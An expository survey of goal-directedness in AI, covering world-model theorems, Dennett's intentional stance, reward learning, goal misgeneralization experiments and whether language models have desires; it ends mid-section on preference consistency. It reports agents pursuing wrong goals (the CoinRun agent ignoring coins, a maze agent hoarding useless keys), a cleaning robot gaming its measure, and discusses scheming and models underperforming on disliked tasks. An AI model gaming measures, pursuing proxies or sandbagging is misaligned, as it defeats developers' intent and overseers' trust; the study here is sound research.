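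According to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. It is hard to attribute such a belief to a model-free agent, which stores a value of 9 for pressing the lever but not the fact that pressing leads to a pellet. Comparing the agent to a person acting out of habit does not solve this problem. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual action is intentional only if the person consciously forms a relevant intention at the time or did so earlier. A driver who changes gear out of habit once learned to do so for a reason, and can stop if the reason goes away. A frozen model-free agent has no such history of its own, though its training did select the action for its results. The case for intent is therefore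 stronger for the agent together with its training, and Kenton and colleagues also attribute agency to that combination.

### What a capable agent must have learned

If acting for reasons requires a world model, it matters whether agents trained without one can acquire it anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents with sufficiently general abilities must contain the information in such a copy.

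The term "world model" needs care here. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use it for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, any of which the agent can eventually reach from any other, and its probabilities never change.
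- The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state, and does not randomise.
- The agent can take on goals that consist of up to n subgoals in order, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

Given n above 1, anyone who can query the agent's policy can then construct an estimate P̂ of each probability that satisfies

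|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.23 of the truth for n = 10 and within 0.07 for n = 100. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because a small absolute error can be many times larger than the event's probability.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot gets up a slippery ramp with probability 0.7. We ask it to make ten attempts, and to show by its first action whether it will aim for at most k successes or for more than k. The chance of at most 6 successes is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. A perfectly competent robot will therefore aim for more than k when k is 6 and for at most k when k is 7. From this switch, we can infer that the probability P is about 7/10. A less competent robot may switch a little too early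 or too late, which adds to the error in our estimate.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the next step, because such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even though their trained agents violated the last assumption by failing completely at some goals. The average error shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that randomise, provided a randomising agent's failure rate is below one half. So an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by acting partly at random.

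The theorem shows that the policy encodes the probabilities, but Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would meet all the theorem's conditions. We could extract the ramp's probability from this table, even though the table would not predict or weigh anything. Real networks are far too small to hold such tables for long goals, so they probably compute many of their answers, but the proof does not establish this.

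The estimate also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues note that one can instead assume the agent performs well according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes, which would help an observer judge the agent by its beliefs.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections to looking for goals inside a system. The first is that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, both across systems and within a single one. A probe, a small classifier used to read a property from a network's internals, might therefore detect cheese-seeking in one mouse and miss it in the next. The second is that an animal need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard base this on work by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues,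 who found that cells in mouse brains tracked how far the animal had got through a task.

Their second objection is that what a goal is about may depend on the environment. A mouse may learn to search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. Someone who examined only the mouse's brain would find a representation of something yellow and might not realize that the mouse was looking for cheese. Similarly, an astronaut may be heading for Venus without knowing that it is the Evening Star.

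Both points are reasons to doubt that a universal goal detector is possible, but they are less of a problem for tests by intervention. We can open the door to find out whether an agent fetches the key as a means, however its network stores the plan. A signal for progress through a task could also keep a mouse going, and so cause goal-directed behaviour without representing the cheese. We can test the yellow mouse by offering it white cheese and a yellow block and seeing which it goes for, much as we moved the robot's lamp away from the desk.

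Rajcic and Søgaard support the first objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and treated the task as the network's goal. They then tested whether a second set of classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks for reliable results, both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem, but they suspect the classifiers failed because networks do not encode goals directly.

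The experiment gives little support to that conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they contained the information about its task. Unless the two tasks had nearly the same solution, anyone could have identified each network's task by testing it on both. The failure shows that these classifiers could not find the information in raw weights, where many different settings produce the same behaviour. Sorting points into two groups is also a goal only in a weak sense, since the networks took no actions and had no outcome to pursue.

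It shows even less about large models, where researchers usually probe activations, the values a network computes while processing a particular input. All the activations in one model come from the same weights, so a probe does not have to work across a thousand different ways of solving a task. Xu and Rivera did find a trace of the training method in activations using a classifier, and Arghal and colleagues have probed the activations of a language model in a grid world (see the section on measuring goal-directedness in language-model agents).

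A successful probe would not be enough either, because a network can carry information that does not affect its choices. Researchers can test whether the information affects them by altering the activations that seem to represent, say, a locked door, and checking whether the agent then acts as if the door were open. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes intervention tests to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable.

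## Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below 20°C and off again when it warms up. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline agent, while Kenton and colleagues consider it an agent only if we count its designers as part of the system. Perhaps both are right, and whether the thermostat is an agent depends on how the observer looks at it.

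In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that goal-directedness always depends on the observer. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that we can measure it only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer has to make first. Like Popa, they use Barandiaran and colleagues' account of agency, which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They claim that each condition requires an arbitrary choice by the observer.

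### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to show that we can draw a system's boundary in more than one place. A person may use a stick to act or to observe, so we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could draw the thermostat's boundary around just the sensor and the switch, or include the heater. If the heater breaks, the smaller system still works, but the larger one fails to warm the room.

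These verdicts do not conflict, because they are about two different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument does not depend on the boundary alone.

**The source of the action.** A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues draw this distinction using Kenton and colleagues' causal graphs, in which a thermostat counts as an agent if the observer includes its designers, but not otherwise. The larger system counts as one only because the designers adapt. In both graphs, the finished thermostat keeps its old rule when someone rewires the heater.

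**The goal.** We can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had a goal. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which we could say has the goal of doing that, and a rock that "aims" to convince everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether the goal helps to explain the behaviour. A working thermostat has a goal if the goal only has to fit its behaviour, but not if the goal must explain more than the rule "heat below 20°C" does.

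A thermostat turns on the heat when the room cools, so it adapts if any change of output in response to an input counts. It does not adapt if its rule has to change. A thermostat that learned when people come home would pass this stricter test, but we could still describe it as following one fixed rule for what to do after each possible history of inputs.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) points out that observers also disagree because they demand different degrees of agency. Philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually set a much higher bar than researchers who use the intentional stance.

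Much of this disagreement is about words. Two people who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts may agree about everything it will do, and both can describe it fully by saying that its output changes but its rule does not. The choice of goal matters more, because two goals can fit the same past behaviour but lead to different predictions about future behaviour. Abel and colleagues say that their case is purely philosophical so far, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

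### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard's question about the mouse and its cheese arises for any goal to which we can add a condition. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Anyone who achieves the second goal also achieves the first, so we can't tell from a quick win which goal the player had.

The thermostat might "want" to keep the room at 20°C, to keep its own sensor at 20°C, or to keep people comfortable. On an ordinary winter day, these goals predict the same behaviour. If we hold a candle under the sensor, the heater turns off and the room gets cold, which suggests that the goal concerns the sensor. But the thermostat could still "want" a warm room and wrongly "believe" that the room is warm. This is the same ambiguity between goal and belief as with the lamp and the desk. A simple thermostat has no second source of information that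 could correct the mistake, so we can't test which explanation is right.

Dennett explains why the problem is so bad for simple devices. The thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to other equipment, so very little about it concerns heat. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device suits fewer other jobs, and it becomes more plausible that its states are about this room and its temperature. He thinks that a complex enough system has only one interpretation in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

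Even people's desires are partly vague. In Dennett's joke, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks, "How many?" The customer has no number in mind but really does want beans. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese in general or cheddar in particular, and still be a fact that it wants food and not water.

### What a score describes

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. They argue that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of that system. They base this partly on the intentional stance. If we ascribe goals to a system because doing so helps us predict its behaviour, several ascriptions may work equally well, and then there is no single goal for the score to measure. They add that if we probe for intentional behaviour, we will find it.

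That last remark is too strong, because a probe can fail to find anything. A mouse that moves at random gets a MEG of 0 for cheese. The fit depends on the system as well as the model. If we keep the model fixed and two mice get different scores, the difference must come from the mice.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we learn little from a score alone. A mouse's MEG, for example, depends on what we assume the mouse can sense. They suggest watching agents in realistic simulations instead, and recording features such as persistence without trying to detect goals. This would be useful, but the observer would still have to decide what the agent is persisting at.

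### Relative but not arbitrary

A passenger walking forward in a train that moves at 30 metres per second might have a velocity of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither velocity is the "real" one, but once we choose a frame, the velocity is fixed and anyone can check it. Similarly, even if agency depends on a frame, it may still be objective within each frame.

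The comparison between agency and velocity is imperfect. Physics has a rule for converting velocities between frames, but Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. The train and the ground are also equally good frames, whereas some ways of describing a system predict its behaviour much better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers might select frames by their predictive or explanatory power, in which case the choice would not be arbitrary.

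### Descriptions that save space

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test for whether a pattern is really there. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has found it. His example is a picture of 900 dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones and so on, in which random noise has changed some of the dots. A full list takes 900 bits. The alternative is to give the rule and then list the exceptions. If a share q of the dots is wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about

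900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits

That comes to 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 730 bits if 25 per cent are, and 900 bits if 50 per cent are. At 50 per cent, the rule saves no bits and the pattern is gone.

MEG measures a similar kind of compression, since a goal that predicts decisions well also allows a shorter record of them. But MEG does not count the length of the goal's own description. If we count it, Shah's contrived utility function fails Dennett's test, because stating the function means listing every action. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, which wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always chooses badly, still passes almost as easily as the sensible explanation. So the test can show that a system's behaviour has the kind of order that goals produce, but not always which goal produced it.

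For the simple thermostat, the rule "heat below 20°C" greatly shortens the record, and adding a goal does not shorten it further. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that explaining an animal's behaviour by thoughts and wants is justified because it groups together actions that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated, such as the different things the animal does to get food. A simple thermostat does only one thing, so there is nothing to group. Dennett's improved thermostat lights the boiler, buys fuel and checks the weather stripping, and the goal of a warm room connects all three.

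Dennett argues that goals are more than a shortcut for observers who cannot do the physics. He considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined Martians, who could predict everything people do from the motion of particles. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. Dennett's reply is that a Martian who predicts the movements but does not see that they are interchangeable has missed a real pattern.

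### When two patterns fit

Dennett does not think there is always one correct interpretation. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both predict her well, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each dismisses the failures of his own theory as noise. Dennett holds that if neither can improve his theory by studying its failures, no deeper fact makes one of them right, and the choice between the theories is up to the observer.

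This is why he rejects Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Switching scales never changes the forecast for tomorrow's weather, but Brown and Jones may disagree about what Ella will do tomorrow.

Dennett's concession is limited, because most interpretations do not predict well enough to compete. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to rely on an AI agent, since two good theories of its goals could differ over the rare action that would do the most harm. Dennett accepts that a closer look at the details might settle a particular case, but only by moving from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. This is easier with software than with Ella, because researchers can often rerun the same system from the same starting point and examine what happens inside.

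Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's. He asks how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern, and argues that a short program can do this if the system really has it. This would exclude using an elaborate key to interpret the cracks in a wall as a game of chess, since the key would supply the chess.

### Usefulness as evidence

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks that Dennett's approach makes agency depend too much on the observer. Dennett sometimes defines an agent as whatever we can usefully predict from the intentional stance. List instead treats that usefulness as evidence of agency. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive. Similarly, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

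On this view, two observers can have different evidence about the same fact. List then has to say what that fact is, and he describes an intentional agent as something that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. For free will, he also requires that these states make a difference to the action: the system would not have acted without them, and would still have acted with them in similar circumstances. The causal tests in the previous section can check conditions of this kind.

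List argues that we don't need to see a thermostat or a chess computer as a choice-making agent, because a plain rule explains each just as well. His argument is more convincing for the thermostat, because a rule for the chess computer, like one for AlphaGo, would be far too long unless it mentioned the objective. List grants in a footnote that a rule that mentions the objective may not eliminate choice.

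He also says that an AI system might qualify if it were so complex that other explanations became infeasible in practice. That cannot be sufficient, because the explanation in terms of goals also has to succeed. Nobody can follow every air current in a storm, but this is no evidence that the storm has goals.

### Systems that talk

People are quick to believe that such explanations succeed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an animation by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw moving triangles and circles as characters chasing, fighting and escaping from one another. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot, attributed understanding to it because of superficial verbal cues. One theory is that evolution favoured this habit because failing to recognise a predator is much more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one.

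Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing intentions in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. They find no strong evidence that language models have genuine intentionality, and they warn that describing a model as wanting or believing something is not evidence that it does. Even experts slip into such language and so assume what they ought to prove.

This is a strong objection to trusting one's impression of a chatbot, but a weaker one to attributing a goal that has predicted new behaviour better than its rivals. Dennett makes a similar distinction when he compares the intentional stance with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He remarks that although people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has ever done so by betting on them.

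With language models, the predictions must cover more than the model's statements about itself, because a model trained on human writing can produce sentences about its wishes whether or not any such wish guides what it does. Freire and colleagues allow for "agentic tools", which pursue specified goals with some independence but without human-like intentions. Their warning therefore does not rule out goal-directedness in the sense that MEG and the causal tests are meant to capture.

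### Stating a claim that others can check

An observer who says that a system has a certain goal should state:

- where the system's boundary lies, for example whether a language-model agent includes its prompt, memory and tools
- which outputs count as decisions, and what the alternatives were
- which outcomes would satisfy the goal, and which similar goals the observer wants to rule out
- what the system can sense and what it knows
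- the conditions of the test, including whether the system keeps learning
- which description without a goal serves as the comparison, and how much better the goal must predict
- which result would count against the claim

Suppose someone claims that Dennett's improved thermostat aims to keep people comfortable, and not just to keep its sensor at 20°C. The system consists of the controller, sensor and camera, but not the boiler. Each minute it decides whether to heat. Its program stays fixed, and earlier trials have shown that it can recognise shivering. We warm the sensor with a candle in a cold room while people shiver in front of the camera. If the claim is right, the thermostat should heat in nearly every minute, whereas a device that aims only to keep its sensor at 20°C should hardly heat. But the simple rule "heat if the sensor is cold or someone is shivering" predicts the same result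 as the claim. To show that the goal adds anything to this rule, the observer has to find a situation the rule does not cover, such as an empty fuel tank, and predict what the thermostat will do.

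## Which goals trained systems have

A company trains a language model to write software. It wants programs that work, but in training it rewards code that passes automated tests, because a computer can run tests millions of times. A customer then asks the finished model to make a web page load in under a second. People often run together four different things here:

| Goal | In this example | How to find out |
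|---|---|---|
| What the developers want | Programs that work | Ask them |
| What the training signal rewards | Code that passes the tests | Read the program that computes the reward |
| What the trained policy pursues | Unknown | Test the model where the other goals call for different actions |
| What the prompt asks for | A page that loads in under a second | Read the prompt |

Only the trained policy's aim has to be discovered by experiment. The policy might pursue working programs, passed tests, the customer's approval or a mixture that changes with the wording of the request. It might also have nothing that counts as a goal.

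### How reward changes a policy

Q-learning, the method behind a well-known system that learned to play Atari games at a human level, shows what reward does. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each step it adjusts that estimate in the direction of an error, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives as

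R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot gets no reward for opening a door and a reward of 10 for then putting down a parcel in the room behind it. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. On the first run, opening the door produces no error, while putting down the parcel produces an error of 10 and raises that estimate to 5. On the second run, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The robot learns to open the door although nobody rewarded it for doing so.

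Suppose a developer trains a robot to open a door by rewarding it when it does. The robot uses the reward only to adjust its estimates of how good each action is, and it chooses actions by comparing those stored estimates. If the developer ends training and removes the reward, the robot will still open the door. The reward therefore explains how the behaviour arose, but we can't conclude from this that the robot now aims at reward. Two policies that act alike throughout training also receive the same reward, so the reward can't determine which one a network learns. That depends partly on which is easier for the network to learn.

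Reward can become an agent's goal, but receiving reward is not enough to make it one. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that stores a table of the reward it expects in each state and looks several steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the highest total. This agent maximises expected reward, but it relies on its table. If the developer moves the reward to another room, the agent will keep visiting the old room until experience corrects the table. A language model that has read about how companies train language models could also, in principle, learn to aim at high scores.

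### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, the game in which Ward and colleagues later tested their definition of intention. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for anything else. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

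The cleaning robot that dumps dirt scores well on a badly chosen measure. The CoinRun agent's measure correctly described what its developers wanted, but the agent scored poorly on it.

Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. By their definition, a policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions but an agent description still predicts it better than a device description does. They tested this on paths in a grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a probability above 0.999 of coming from an agent. For a system that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. However, Langosco and colleagues constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes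 infeasible in complex environments. This test therefore supports the definition more than it supports any claim about the CoinRun agent.

That agent's behaviour fit two possible goals, running right and running to the wall at the end. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which favours running right as the goal.

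The system also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. With the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the agent passed through it. So training with a single reward had given the two parts of the system different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inferred the system's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

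"Run right and jump over things" could be a simple rule, like the one that explained the wall-follower in Orseau and colleagues' grid. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the agent plans, and they say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Another of their experiments is harder to explain by a fixed direction of travel. In a maze of keys and chests, an agent earned reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding more keys meant more reward. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory at the top of the screen. The agent had learned to pursue keys, which had been a means to reward in training,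 even when they no longer helped it earn any.

More varied training reduces goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, it fell sharply when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. A maze task needed more variation. The agent had learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. *CoinRun* (2023) instead has the agent keep learning in the test levels, without any information about reward, and reports that it then pursued the coin.

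Varying the coin's position works because the developers know that position is the problem, but often they won't know which feature to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, and a developer can't vary every pair of features that happen to go together. These experiments show that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but they used small networks playing simple games, so they don't show how often this happens in a large language model.

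### Which kinds of training produce agents

The systems in these experiments were all trained with reinforcement learning. Butlin argues that this matters because reinforcement learning produces agents, while supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers, does not.

He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when thought governs it. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets Dretske's conditions:

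- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its surroundings. A state of the bird's visual system goes with red pellets.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state. The bird pecks.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation. Pecking in that state brought the bird food.

The learning requirement excludes a thermostat, because its makers built in the link between cold and heating.

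Butlin objects that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, meets the conditions too. In training, AlexNet assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories for each picture, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to bring the answer closer to the correct label. A pattern inside the network that correlates with pandas came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin says it lacks learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Such learning uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it promotes some form of feedback over a whole episode. The robot learned to open the door because of what it could do afterwards, whereas AlexNet's answer has no effect on which picture comes next.

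On this account, goals come from a system's history, as biological functions do. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped their owners reproduce, but a heart has no goals. A system has a goal when we can explain its outputs by how they contributed in the past to greater reward over episodes of interaction.

On Butlin's account, a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-learning agent's recorded behavior is not an agent, even if it behaves identically. He also holds that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its developers freeze it, because its past learning still explains what it does. Kenton and colleagues generally deny agency to a frozen policy on its own.

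For predicting what a system will do, a perfect copy is as good as the original. The copy would also pass Ward and colleagues' test, since it would leave the key on its hook whenever the original did. Butlin can accept this, because he says his account is about which standards of success apply to a system, not about what makes an animal's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual. In CoinRun, the goal that sets the standard of success differs from the goal that predicts behaviour. The agent's moves persisted because they led to coins, so by the standard set by its history, running past a coin is a mistake. But to predict what the agent will do, we should assume it is trying to go right.

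Developers train most language models in both ways. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and its guesses don't change the text. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model has never learned to exploit this. Even if a model looks ahead to likely continuations before choosing a word, it may do so only to predict the next word better.

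Many models then go through reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human judgements of its replies. He does not work out the consequences for such models, but he says that to be agents they would need training in which outputs affect later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole sequences. Whether InstructGPT meets these conditions depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, it changes the next input, and the final rating evaluates the sequence. If the whole reply is one output, the training is more like learning which of several slot machines pays best, where each choice brings a reward but changes nothing else. Butlin says that systems built for such problems are generally not agents.

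A coding agent that runs a command, reads the result and picks its next command meets his conditions on either count, provided training rewarded it for the outcome of the whole task. He also thinks a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of its behaviour. Reinforcement may have had little effect on much of a language model's behaviour, such as its grammar, but a large effect on its habit of running the tests before it reports back.

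### Whether language models want anything

Butlin's conditions concern a minimal sort of agency. Philosophers have also asked whether language models have desires in the sense that people and animals do. Many approach the question through interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Davidson. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well.

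Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose that a good explanation in terms of mental states such as beliefs makes predictions that are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to derive. On their account, such explanations of language models do fairly well on all three criteria. For example, a model told that Lu is a professor of French history will say that Lu teaches students and reads French. This is easy to predict if we say the model believes that Lu is a French history professor, but nobody could predict it from the full explanation, which involves billions of weights.

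The hypothesis can hold even if the model makes some errors. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself on every question, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald's main argument uses an example in which a user asks a model for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, and the model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text, where nobody used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for someone. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the user supplied this intention, because the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same request. They count the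 example as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They agree that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, but they find it implausible that language models have such intentions, so they conclude that what the models write is meaningless. Which argument one accepts depends on whether one is more confident that the story is about Robespierre or that the program has no intentions. Even if Lederman and Mahowald are right, an intention to use a name in one story is very little evidence about whether a model has lasting goals.

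Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat knowledge and desire separately. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world. One of their examples is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Using probes, researchers could predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But representing the board doesn't amount to wanting to win, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have desires.

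Their main worry is instability, since a slight change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. The second reply is hard to test, because almost anything a chatbot writes could be an attempt to please. It can be tested when pleasing the user conflicts with another goal, for example when a user plainly hopes to hear something false.

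The version of the paper published in 2026 also discusses agents that write software. These agents divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise their plans when something fails, and Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to explain this by beliefs about the code and a desire to do what the user asked. They then give three reasons for caution:

- The user's prompt supplies the goal.
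- Each session starts afresh, without memories of earlier ones.
- Pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape what the agent does, with no clear order of priority among them.

The origin of the goal is a weak reason, because the objections to the argument from design apply here too. The lack of memory is not much stronger, since a desire that lasts an hour can still guide what the agent does during that hour. The competing influences are a more serious reason. If an agent's developer tells it never to delete files and its user asks for a clean folder, "it wants to do what the user asked" may predict the wrong action, and there may be no other single goal that predicts better.

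Goldstein and Lederman took up the question together in 2025. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, recommends their account of how ideas like Dennett's might apply to language models. In earlier papers, Lederman and Mahowald think there is some evidence for desires if interpretationism is true, while Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence does not settle the matter. But both pairs would change their minds if models turned out to be much more or much less consistent.

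Researchers could instead look for desires inside the network. They would describe the roles that beliefs, desires and intentions play, then look for an internal state that plays exactly one of them. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises doubts about whether current tools can do this even in standard cases. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals, but they point out that a state may not be a belief or a desire if it guides behaviour under one prompt and not under another.

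### Goals that can be changed separately

R-Max stores its goal in one place, a table of rewards. If someone replaces the table, the same search will find the way to a different goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. He pictures a "goal slot" next to a "goal-pursuing engine" that contains the world model, the reasoning about means and the other capabilities. In messy goal-directedness, behaviour comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, so it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills or beliefs. Carlsmith admits that the distinction is not fully clear to him, and thinks of it as a spectrum with people somewhere in the middle.

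Carlsmith expects training to push AI systems towards both explicit reasoning about means and rules of thumb. Varied tasks favour explicit reasoning, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours rules of thumb. People show both. They can work out how to do a task they have never met, which suggests a fairly general ability to reason about means, but they also reach for a biscuit because they have just walked past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may beat a colleague who reasons through every trade, but then do badly when trading cryptocurrencies.

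His best example concerns two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work. Bob would probably do the job worse than Fred, because he would be gentler and slower with the cages and distracted by distress, so his goals aren't cleanly separate from his skills. A model that secretly disliked its training task might also perform it worse, so we can't assume that a hidden motive would leave its performance unchanged.

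Language models seem to be clean in one respect, because the prompt works rather like a goal slot. A user can replace "translate this letter" with "find the bug in this program" and the same weights will serve the new task. But models may also be messy, because whatever leads them to follow instructions, refuse some of them or cut corners comes from training rather than the prompt, and it may have no single location that a developer could edit. This would not make a model harmless, since, as Carlsmith notes, people have messy goals and still seek power. It would make the model's behaviour in new situations harder to predict from any short statement of its goals. Carlsmith considers confusion about this one of the most likely ways the whole discussion of AI alignment could be misguided.

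### How consistent models' preferences are

If a language model has something like a utility function, its choices should be consistent with one another. The coherence theorems can't show whether they are, so researchers have measured how consistent models' choices are.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models of many sizes to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 short descriptions. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, and then gave every outcome a utility with an average μ and a spread σ. The model's probability of choosing A over B is then

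P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

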